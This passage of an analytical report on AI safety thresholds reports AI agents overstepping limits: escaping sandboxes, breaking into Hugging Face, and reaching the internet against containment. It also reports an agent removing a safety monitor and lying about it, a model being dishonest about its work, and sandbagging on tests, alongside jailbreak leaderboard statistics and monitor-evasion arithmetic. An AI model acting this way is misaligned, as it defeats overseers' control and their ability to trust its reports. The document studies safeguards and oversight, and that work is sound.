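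These errors make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. In the first section's formula, tα + f(1 − α), t is 0.764 and f is 0.023, so an attack needs a true success rate α of about 98% to score 75% on average. An attack that truly works on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fall short of the threshold. FAR.AI has therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. It is unlikely to have counted any falsely, since an attack that never worked would score only about 2%.

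The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of real successes. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps partly because the graders missed successes. But the estimated miss rate comes from only 60 real successes, and the same graders recognised ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Both companies' systems also blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered, so their protection in this domain probably is better.

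Grading errors probably don't explain why the strongest models did so well. The 600 answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two earlier models that also resisted most attacks. After the review, the red team counted no real successes among those 200.

### Two models held and two did not

FAR.AI tested these four models in the week of 13 July or shortly before.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
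|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Someone with that expert's experience would need only one or two tries to find one.

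A newer model was not necessarily safer. Grok 4.5 resisted the biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but in every other domain the expert's attacks yielded about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, gives two reasons why safeguards are stronger in biology, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with him. Developers' voluntary commitments focused on biology first, and dangerous questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry.

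### The price of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are the money FAR.AI spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so *AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates the expected cost of finding the first. In simplified notation, the formula is:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × R

- c is the price of one attempt.
- s is the average chance that a candidate attack passes a quick screen of 8 attempts. The attacker tests the survivors up to 103 times to make sure they are reliable.
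- V is the number of candidates.
- W is the number of candidates expected to pass both the screen and the longer test.
- R is 1 if the successful attacks are all distinct, and higher if many are near-copies.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, 20 pass both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate, costing about $1.28. They test 1,000 ÷ 20 × 1.5 = 75 candidates, so the first universal jailbreak costs about $96.

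FAR.AI includes R because it considers one large weakness harder to find than many scattered ones. That is questionable if an attacker picks candidates at random, because the chance that the next pick succeeds then depends only on how many candidates work.

If no candidate works, W is zero and the cost is infinite. FAR.AI then sets W to 3, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, and reports the result as a lower bound with 95% confidence. In the example, if no candidate passes the screen, each one costs 80 cents and the bound is about $267. The bound is about $3,400 for an attacker who skips the screen and tests every candidate 103 times.

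By this formula, the bound should vary with each model's price and with whether the attacker uses the screen. But FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 for both strong models, for biology on both weak models, and for attackers with and without the screen. The figure is therefore safer to read as a rough measure of how far FAR.AI searched than as the price of breaking Fable 5.

The choice of formula also changes the cost estimates for the weak models. The cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is $24 when calculated as an average, $206 for an attacker who screens candidates, and $954 for one who doesn't. The ranking of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions, so the dollar figures are better for comparing models than for judging whether one is safe enough.

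Even the bound for the strong models is not very high. The novice in the UK AI Security Institute's example safety case has up to $30,000, about twice that bound. Finding no universal attack among 1,000 random ones shows only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal, so up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal.

All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the cost of building those tools. An attacker without them might pay far more, or nothing if someone posts a working jailbreak.

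### Attackers who adapt

The first version of the standard excludes attacks that adapt to the model's behavior, even though real attackers learn from refusals. FAR.AI left them out because each needs its own search against the live model, which would be too expensive to repeat for every attack and request.

Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt, as Help Net Security reported in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of any model in conversations, about 8%. A test with fixed attacks could therefore rank models in the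 wrong order, although the gap FAR.AI found between the strongest and weakest models it tested is probably too large for adaptive attacks to reverse.

A determined expert can break even the strong models, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in weeks, according to The Cognitive Revolution. That is a great improvement on $58, but a perfect score might suggest much stronger security.

### Jailbroken models keep their abilities

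FAR.AI's graders check whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct, so an attack could count as a success even if the answer is full of errors and gives the attacker no uplift.

Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 relied partly on the argument that jailbreaks make answers worse, but the company's own researchers have since weakened that argument. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak they used whichever of ten ways of asking worked best, as a careful attacker would. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, at its highest effort, lost only 7.7%.

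In the most worrying result, an automated attack that adapts to its target got past Anthropic's filters almost every time and barely reduced the strongest model's abilities. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

The evidence is narrower than that recommendation. The tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, all the models came from one company, and most of the jailbreaks don't get past current filters. Losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test where the model carried out a longer task itself, the average loss was 40%. An attacker who needs help with a whole project may therefore lose more than these averages suggest. Still, a developer that wants to rely on the loss should now have to measure it for its own model.

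Even correct answers would not establish uplift, because FAR.AI does not compare them with any baseline.

### Training to the test

Developers could meet a published standard without making their models much safer. Before publication, FAR.AI sent its full findings to every company it tested. A company could train its filter to recognise those 1,500 attacks and do well when tested again.

Some of this is desirable, since the standard is meant to get developers to block known attacks. The pool is also large, so if testers draw 1,000 new combinations each time, a developer can't pass by memorising the old ones. But the developer could still learn to recognise the 67 building blocks, and its score would then be weak evidence about attacks that use anything else. FAR.AI plans to expand the list, and will have to do so regularly because, as Davies notes, attacks become more sophisticated as defences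 improve.

Like the three tests in the Fable 5 dispute, the standard sets no limit on refusals of harmless requests. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another public test of safeguards, pairs every harmful prompt with a similar harmless one and reports both failure rates. FAR.AI could do the same and require a model to pass on both.

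### When the whole industry lags

Courts use a comparable idea to decide whether a company was negligent. They ask whether it took reasonable care, and industry practice is often good evidence of what counts as reasonable. A company that skipped a cheap precaution all its competitors take will find that hard to defend. FAR.AI's results could serve as this kind of evidence because they identify attacks that two developers stop and two others don't.

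But ordinary practice is not always reasonable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A US appeals court held the owner liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices.

FAR.AI avoids part of this problem by basing its standard on what the best developers do instead of the average one. Two of the four leading models failed, and FAR.AI did not lower the standard to let them pass. But the standard still can't require a defence that nobody has built. Before Anthropic and OpenAI deployed their layered filters in 2025, almost anyone could jailbreak most models, and a standard based on what developers did then would have passed nearly all of them.

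Models that people can download and run themselves present this problem today. FAR.AI tests every leading release of this kind and has never needed more than a few hours to break one, according to The Cognitive Revolution. It left them out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard, and has promised to add a section for them. They could all pass with very weak protection if FAR.AI compares them only with each other, but they may all fail if it compares them with Fable 5, because their developers can't filter what people do on their own computers. A limit on risk would avoid this difficulty, since a successful attack does the same harm whichever kind of model the attacker used.

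### Responses and later tests

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that FAR.AI counts jailbreaks without rating their severity, which the Frontier Model Forum's framework would do. But under its standard, FAR.AI claims only that Gemini fell to attacks that other developers stop, and Shah's objection doesn't address that. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

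Developers also disagree about which findings matter. Gleave says one company treated a universal jailbreak as a top priority, while another responded to a similar finding by saying a fix was "not on our roadmap". In AI Frontiers, he and Rich Barton-Cooper argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard with each major release. Other groups have also begun to test newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the company Gray Swan that covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7. In its tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, a kind of attack that FAR.AI's first version leaves out. Most of the tracker's 17 tests measure other behavior,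 such as cheating on an assigned task, which can happen without an attacker.

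## Safeguards against the model's own actions, where no adversary is fixed

Most of the thresholds described so far concern attacks by people, such as burglars, spies and jailbreakers. But an AI *agent*, a model that works through a task on its own using software tools, can cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, a group of its agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then had to decide how much protection was enough against its own models.

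Protection against a model's own actions relies on three kinds of safeguard. *Alignment* training makes a model more likely to behave as its developer intends. *Containment* limits what the model can reach, usually by running it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. *Monitoring* means watching what the model does so that people or programs can step in.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

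OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the July break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

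On 20 September, another agent reached the internet from a training environment meant to be offline. OpenAI had asked it to identify someone from clues in a blog post. When its search tool found nothing useful, the agent tried other routes until one worked. It then sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including "What is the capital of France", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. OpenAI ended that run and halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

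According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff took more than two hours to stop it by hand. Neither assumption covered whether OpenAI could stop a run in time.

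A week later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and was worse about asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal one about a model that would not have served users well.

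OpenAI thus used its own previous release as the baseline for the new model. The result was clear in this case, but a model as honest as GPT-6 Astra is not necessarily safe. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*.

### What OpenAI says a developer must show

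On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" because AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

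Under the proposed procedure, as Bu Shuqing describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes an argument that covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later discovers a problem that could undermine the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to pause every affected run. Auditors should get enough access to check the claims.

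The guidelines also ask developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and to set "blocking thresholds" for this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Neither account gives a figure for these thresholds. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the review to later stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before outside customers can use it. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned. Later, as the model gets access to more systems, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's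 capabilities and access.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used the same word on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes standards for the whole industry.

| OpenAI's decision or document | What it wants shown | Passing value |
|---|---|---|
| Pause announcement, 18 August | Aligned behaviour throughout training, stronger isolation, and monitoring of runs that use tools | None for behaviour or isolation; time limits for responding to alerts |
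| Incident report, 25 September | The gap is closed and more red-teaming is complete | None |
| Training guidelines, 28 September | A reviewed argument about alignment, containment and monitoring | Asks developers to set thresholds and deadlines |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Alignment compared with the previous model | None announced beforehand |
| Staged review, 18 November | Protections "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access | None |
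| Industry proposal, 30 November | "Sufficient safeguards" at each new capability threshold, starting with how well people can monitor the model | None |

The time limits are the most specific part of the August post. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. After the September failure, OpenAI built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. An inspector could check all three times, but a company could meet them even if its agents misbehaved every day.

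### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while companies train and test agents. ExecutiveGov explains that the agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order requires it.

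The main term, "SI control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures, according to a summary in the National Law Review. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent follows a command that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the computer system is harmed, a control incident originates in the AI system.

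This definition separates cases with an attacker from cases without one. The distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for an intruder or a fault in training, but it is less helpful to the people whose systems an agent damages. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the definition excludes agents acting on hidden commands. He also points out that the guidance is mainly for companies that train or test agents, although none of the outside organisations harmed in recent incidents was doing either at the time. NIST may address some of this later. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one set of guidance for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

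The agencies tell operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. This resembles assuming an adversary, but the agencies don't specify how capable the agents are or how much time they have. Operators could follow the advice while expecting agents of very different ability.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that work should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Before a restart, operators should check that the monitors and shutdown controls work and that the improved controls would have caught the incident. They should also record the risk they are accepting. The agencies specify who decides and much of the test procedure but not what result is good enough, so two companies with identical evidence could make opposite decisions and both comply.

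Making named people decide still has some value. The written record would let a court or regulator see what the leaders knew, and the National Law Review's contributors expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. But the leaders who have to be satisfied also lose out with every week of delay. The agencies recommend outside auditors, who can report weak controls but can't stop a run. OpenAI's guidelines have a similar weakness, since they give vetoes only to its own senior managers. Mowshowitz would ideally also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff.

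### Where a threshold based on an attacker still works

Nuclear regulators describe an attacker and test the plant against it, so they don't have to rely on the owner being satisfied with its security. This method and others like it need four things.

- *An independent estimate of the attacker's ability*, such as the NRC makes for nuclear plants.
- *An ability that holds still between reviews.* Otherwise a pass may be out of date before the next test.
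- *Testers who can imitate the attacker*, as the NRC's mock attack teams do.
- *An attacker separate from the thing protected.* Otherwise the developer can't lock the attacker out, and may strengthen it by improving the product.

| Condition | Anonymous public users | People who download the weights | Plain accidents | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | Partly | For today's attackers only | No attacker to estimate | Partly, if the model shows what it can do |
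| Stable ability | Yes, if reviews are frequent | No | Not needed | No |
| Testers who can imitate it | Mostly | With today's methods only | Ordinary use is the test | Increasingly, only other models |
| Separate attacker | Yes | Yes, but the attacker holds the safeguards too | No attacker | No |

Anonymous users of a public model meet the conditions reasonably well. The developer doesn't know who they are, but an outside body such as the UK AI Security Institute can measure how long skilled people need to defeat the safeguards. Like Clymer and colleagues, the developer can also estimate how skill and patience vary across the population of attackers, instead of choosing one attacker. Users learn new methods, but the developer can update its filter and test again within days. Red-teamers can use the same website as everyone else.

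A developer can't update weights that people have downloaded, so it would have to anticipate every attacker for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $100,000 at release, and the cost halves every year. A novice with $30,000 can't afford it at first, but after two years it costs $25,000, so safeguards that passed at release now fail. People who download the model can also experiment on it in private, without losing an account. For models with downloadable weights, it makes more sense to ask whether the release would be acceptable with no safeguards at all.

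An agent can cause an accident without an attacker, for example by misreading an instruction and deleting the wrong folder. Since the agent wasn't looking for a weakness, the developer can count how often such accidents happen in realistic use. The usual limits on testing for rare failures still apply.

The agent that reached the internet in September fits neither description well. Nothing suggests that it was trying to harm anyone, but it kept trying after its first attempts failed. Containment therefore has to withstand a deliberate search for weaknesses, as a filter does, even if the model has no hostile aim.

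The model fully meets none of the four conditions. Developers can measure its abilities only if it uses them in the test, and those abilities change as training continues. People can imitate it only while they can match its skill. It also isn't separate from what the developer is protecting, because the model being guarded may also write the company's code. OpenAI expects its models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. A nuclear plant also has to consider insiders, but it can run without any particular guard, whereas an AI developer has no product without the model.

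### Using the strongest model as the attacker

The main proposal for this setting is to treat the model as the attacker and have the strongest models available try to break the containment. OpenAI already does this continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries, or communicate with agents they shouldn't contact. The September guidelines recommend using versions of the model saved during training, after a safety analysis. The federal agencies also recommend red-teaming by people and AI systems.

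OpenAI described one round of this work on 23 October, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. It gave teams of agents isolated copies of its own infrastructure, with the code and configuration details. The agents found several ways through its internal barriers and a serious flaw in widely used software. Outside evaluators cautioned that they had not verified all the fixes.

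With this method, the developer doesn't have to guess an attacker's budget or wait for an intelligence report, because the attacker is a version of the system it needs to contain. The test gets harder automatically when a better model arrives, whereas RAND's attacker descriptions stay fixed. Giving the agents the code makes the test conservative, much as lending open samples does for smart cards. Agents can also repeat an attack thousands of times, which is impractical for human teams.

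A developer could turn the method into a sufficiency threshold by requiring, for example, that 100 agents running its strongest model, with the full code and two weeks to work, never escape a copy of the sandbox. The developer could publish this rule in advance, and the sandbox could fail the test. OpenAI describes the testing in its November post but doesn't set a passing result like this for its reviews.

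When a sandbox is tested against the model it contains, the standard rises as the model improves. A sandbox that passed in March and again in September has met two different standards, so the results don't show whether the public is any safer. During training, the model may also become stronger than any version the sandbox has been tested against. Suppose its hacking ability, on some agreed scale, grows by 5% a week. That ability will grow by about 48% between tests if the developer tests every eight weeks (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48), and by 5% if it tests weekly.

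To schedule tests by ability instead of by date, a developer needs a measure that it can read throughout training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in November for a related purpose. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data. If those figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability for the right piece was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A developer could, for instance, repeat its containment tests at every drop of 0.02.

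Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI. That limit would be a capability threshold, and it wouldn't define what monitoring is good enough. He acknowledges that developers use different test data, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A model could therefore get much better at escaping without triggering a new test. OpenAI's values also come from its private code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

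A more serious problem is that a model may show less than it can do, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it among the risks that need research. Suppose an agent escapes a sandbox in 20% of trials when it tries its best, but it recognises most tests and tries in only one trial out of ten. The measured escape rate is then 2%, and a series of 100 trials has a 13% chance of recording no escapes (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the agent never tries when it recognises a test, adding more trials doesn't help.

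Developers can look for signs of this by planting flaws. Suppose engineers add 50 flaws to a copy of the sandbox, and the agents find 45 of them along with 18 real ones. If real flaws are no harder to find than planted ones, the agents found 90% of both, so there were about 20 real flaws and about two remain. Agents that missed flaws a weaker model could find would be either less able than expected or not trying. But this method wouldn't reveal an agent that reported all 50 planted flaws and kept quiet about one real one.

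A test model may share the blind spots of the model it stands in for. This is less serious for red-teaming alone, because the contained model can't use a flaw that neither model can find. It becomes dangerous when the contained model has learned something the test model hasn't, or when a related model also does the monitoring. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of bad actions. Adding a second monitor that fails independently would reduce the share missed by both to 0.25%. If the second monitor comes from the same family and misses 60% of what the first misses, that share is 3%, 12 times as high.

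The federal agencies advise investigators to verify important facts with humans and with models outside the family involved. To red-team containment this way, a developer would need to give its security code to a rival's model or let an outside body run the test. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. That body could hold several companies' models for this purpose.

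Finally, the test itself can do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test of hacking skills. The agencies therefore advise using AI systems for red-teaming only where actions outside the task couldn't harm critical systems. This is sensible, but it often excludes the most realistic tests.

### Limits on the incident rate

A developer could instead count incidents and set a limit, such as one serious control incident per million hours of agent work. The federal definition now lets companies count the same kind of event. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, so counting them would show sooner whether the safeguards were getting worse.

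OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, according to TechRadar, but the TechRadar piece's tally suggests more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Reporting to the federal agencies is largely voluntary, and companies rarely publish how many hours their agents worked, so outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate.

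A limit on reported incidents can also favor companies with poor monitoring. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and detects 90% of them, while another has 30 and detects 20%. The first reports nine and the second reports six, so the more dangerous company looks safer and might pass a limit of seven. An auditor could correct for this by staging harmless incidents and recording how many the monitors catch, but staged incidents may be easier to spot than real ones.

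Mowshowitz wants companies to count any attempt or intention to break a rule as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it or the model strategically gives up. This would provide much more data and wouldn't let a strong sandbox hide a badly aligned model. But an investigator usually has to infer intention from the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

The acceptable rate is also in dispute. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that training should go ahead only if a company can guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that any difficulty in guaranteeing this is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if OpenAI paid for the damage and could easily afford it, but he would treat damage without an upper limit differently. His position seems reasonable for minor nuisances, which an incident rate can measure.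 However, past rates are weak evidence about a first catastrophe, and counting incidents can't provide the guarantee of zero that Heelan wants.

### Conditions that stop the work

A developer can also set conditions for stopping without estimating how much harm is likely. METR found that early safety policies included conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's newer rules more directly define events that can trigger a stop. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by a deadline. The federal agencies want companies to have shutdown policies for control failures and for monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering.

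Engineers can test such rules by replaying past incidents. OpenAI replayed the July incident to its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about half an hour after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. If staff had used the full half hour to decide, they would still have had more than 29 hours left before the break-in. That margin depends on how fast agents work. If the time agents needed halved every six months, a 30-hour margin would shrink to less than an hour in two and a half years. The agents in a replay also can't adapt, as real ones might.

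False alarms under strict rules can take up a lot of staff time. Suppose monitors check a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000. At up to 30 minutes each, the 100 false alarms could take up to 50 hours of staff time a day. A manager who wants to keep training on schedule may then make the monitors less sensitive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

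A stopping rule doesn't settle when to start again. After the September pause, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and resume training. Mowshowitz had made a similar criticism after an earlier case, in which OpenAI withdrew an internal model from staff use and improved its monitoring. When OpenAI replayed some of that model's misbehaviour, the improved monitoring caught considerably more of it, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the monitoring as an extra layer of defence but argued that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching individual problems in a misaligned model.

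Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, defended the company's approach as careful measurement combined with an engineering mentality. His defence is convincing if each incident leads engineers to a cause they can remove, but much weaker if training keeps producing the same behaviour in new forms. A rule could require the developer to provide evidence of which is happening before a restart, for example by retraining a small model without the suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI's guidelines recommend such experiments for serious incidents, although a small model may not behave like a large one.

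### Safety cases without a single number

A safety case can combine all this evidence without reducing it to one figure. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The approach suits safeguards against a model's own actions because a developer might have red-team results for the sandbox, replay tests for the monitors and surveys of the model's behaviour, with no sound way to add them into a single score.

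Because OpenAI had written down what its safety case assumed, it could say exactly which assumption had failed in the September incident. A company that had stated only that its safeguards were sufficient could have argued that one agent's harmless questions to a chatbot did not undermine that claim.

The weakness is that a safety case has to show a system is "acceptably safe", a term that still has to be defined. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no "unacceptable risk", so somebody still has to decide which risks are unacceptable. People who want to start a training run may also write a persuasive case for it. OpenAI's required dissent should help, provided the person writing it can oppose the training team without being penalized. Mowshowitz thinks the full list of measures would greatly improve on current practice. He also worries about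 relying on lists of known risks, and doubts that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

A developer could make such a safety case easier to test by listing, for each assumption, an observation that would prove it wrong and a date for the next check. For example, the assumption that the model cannot reach the internet would be wrong if any agent reached it, and the assumption that the developer can stop any run within five minutes would be wrong if a drill took longer. Some assumptions can't be tested this way, because nobody yet knows which observation would reliably show, for instance, that a model is hiding its abilities.
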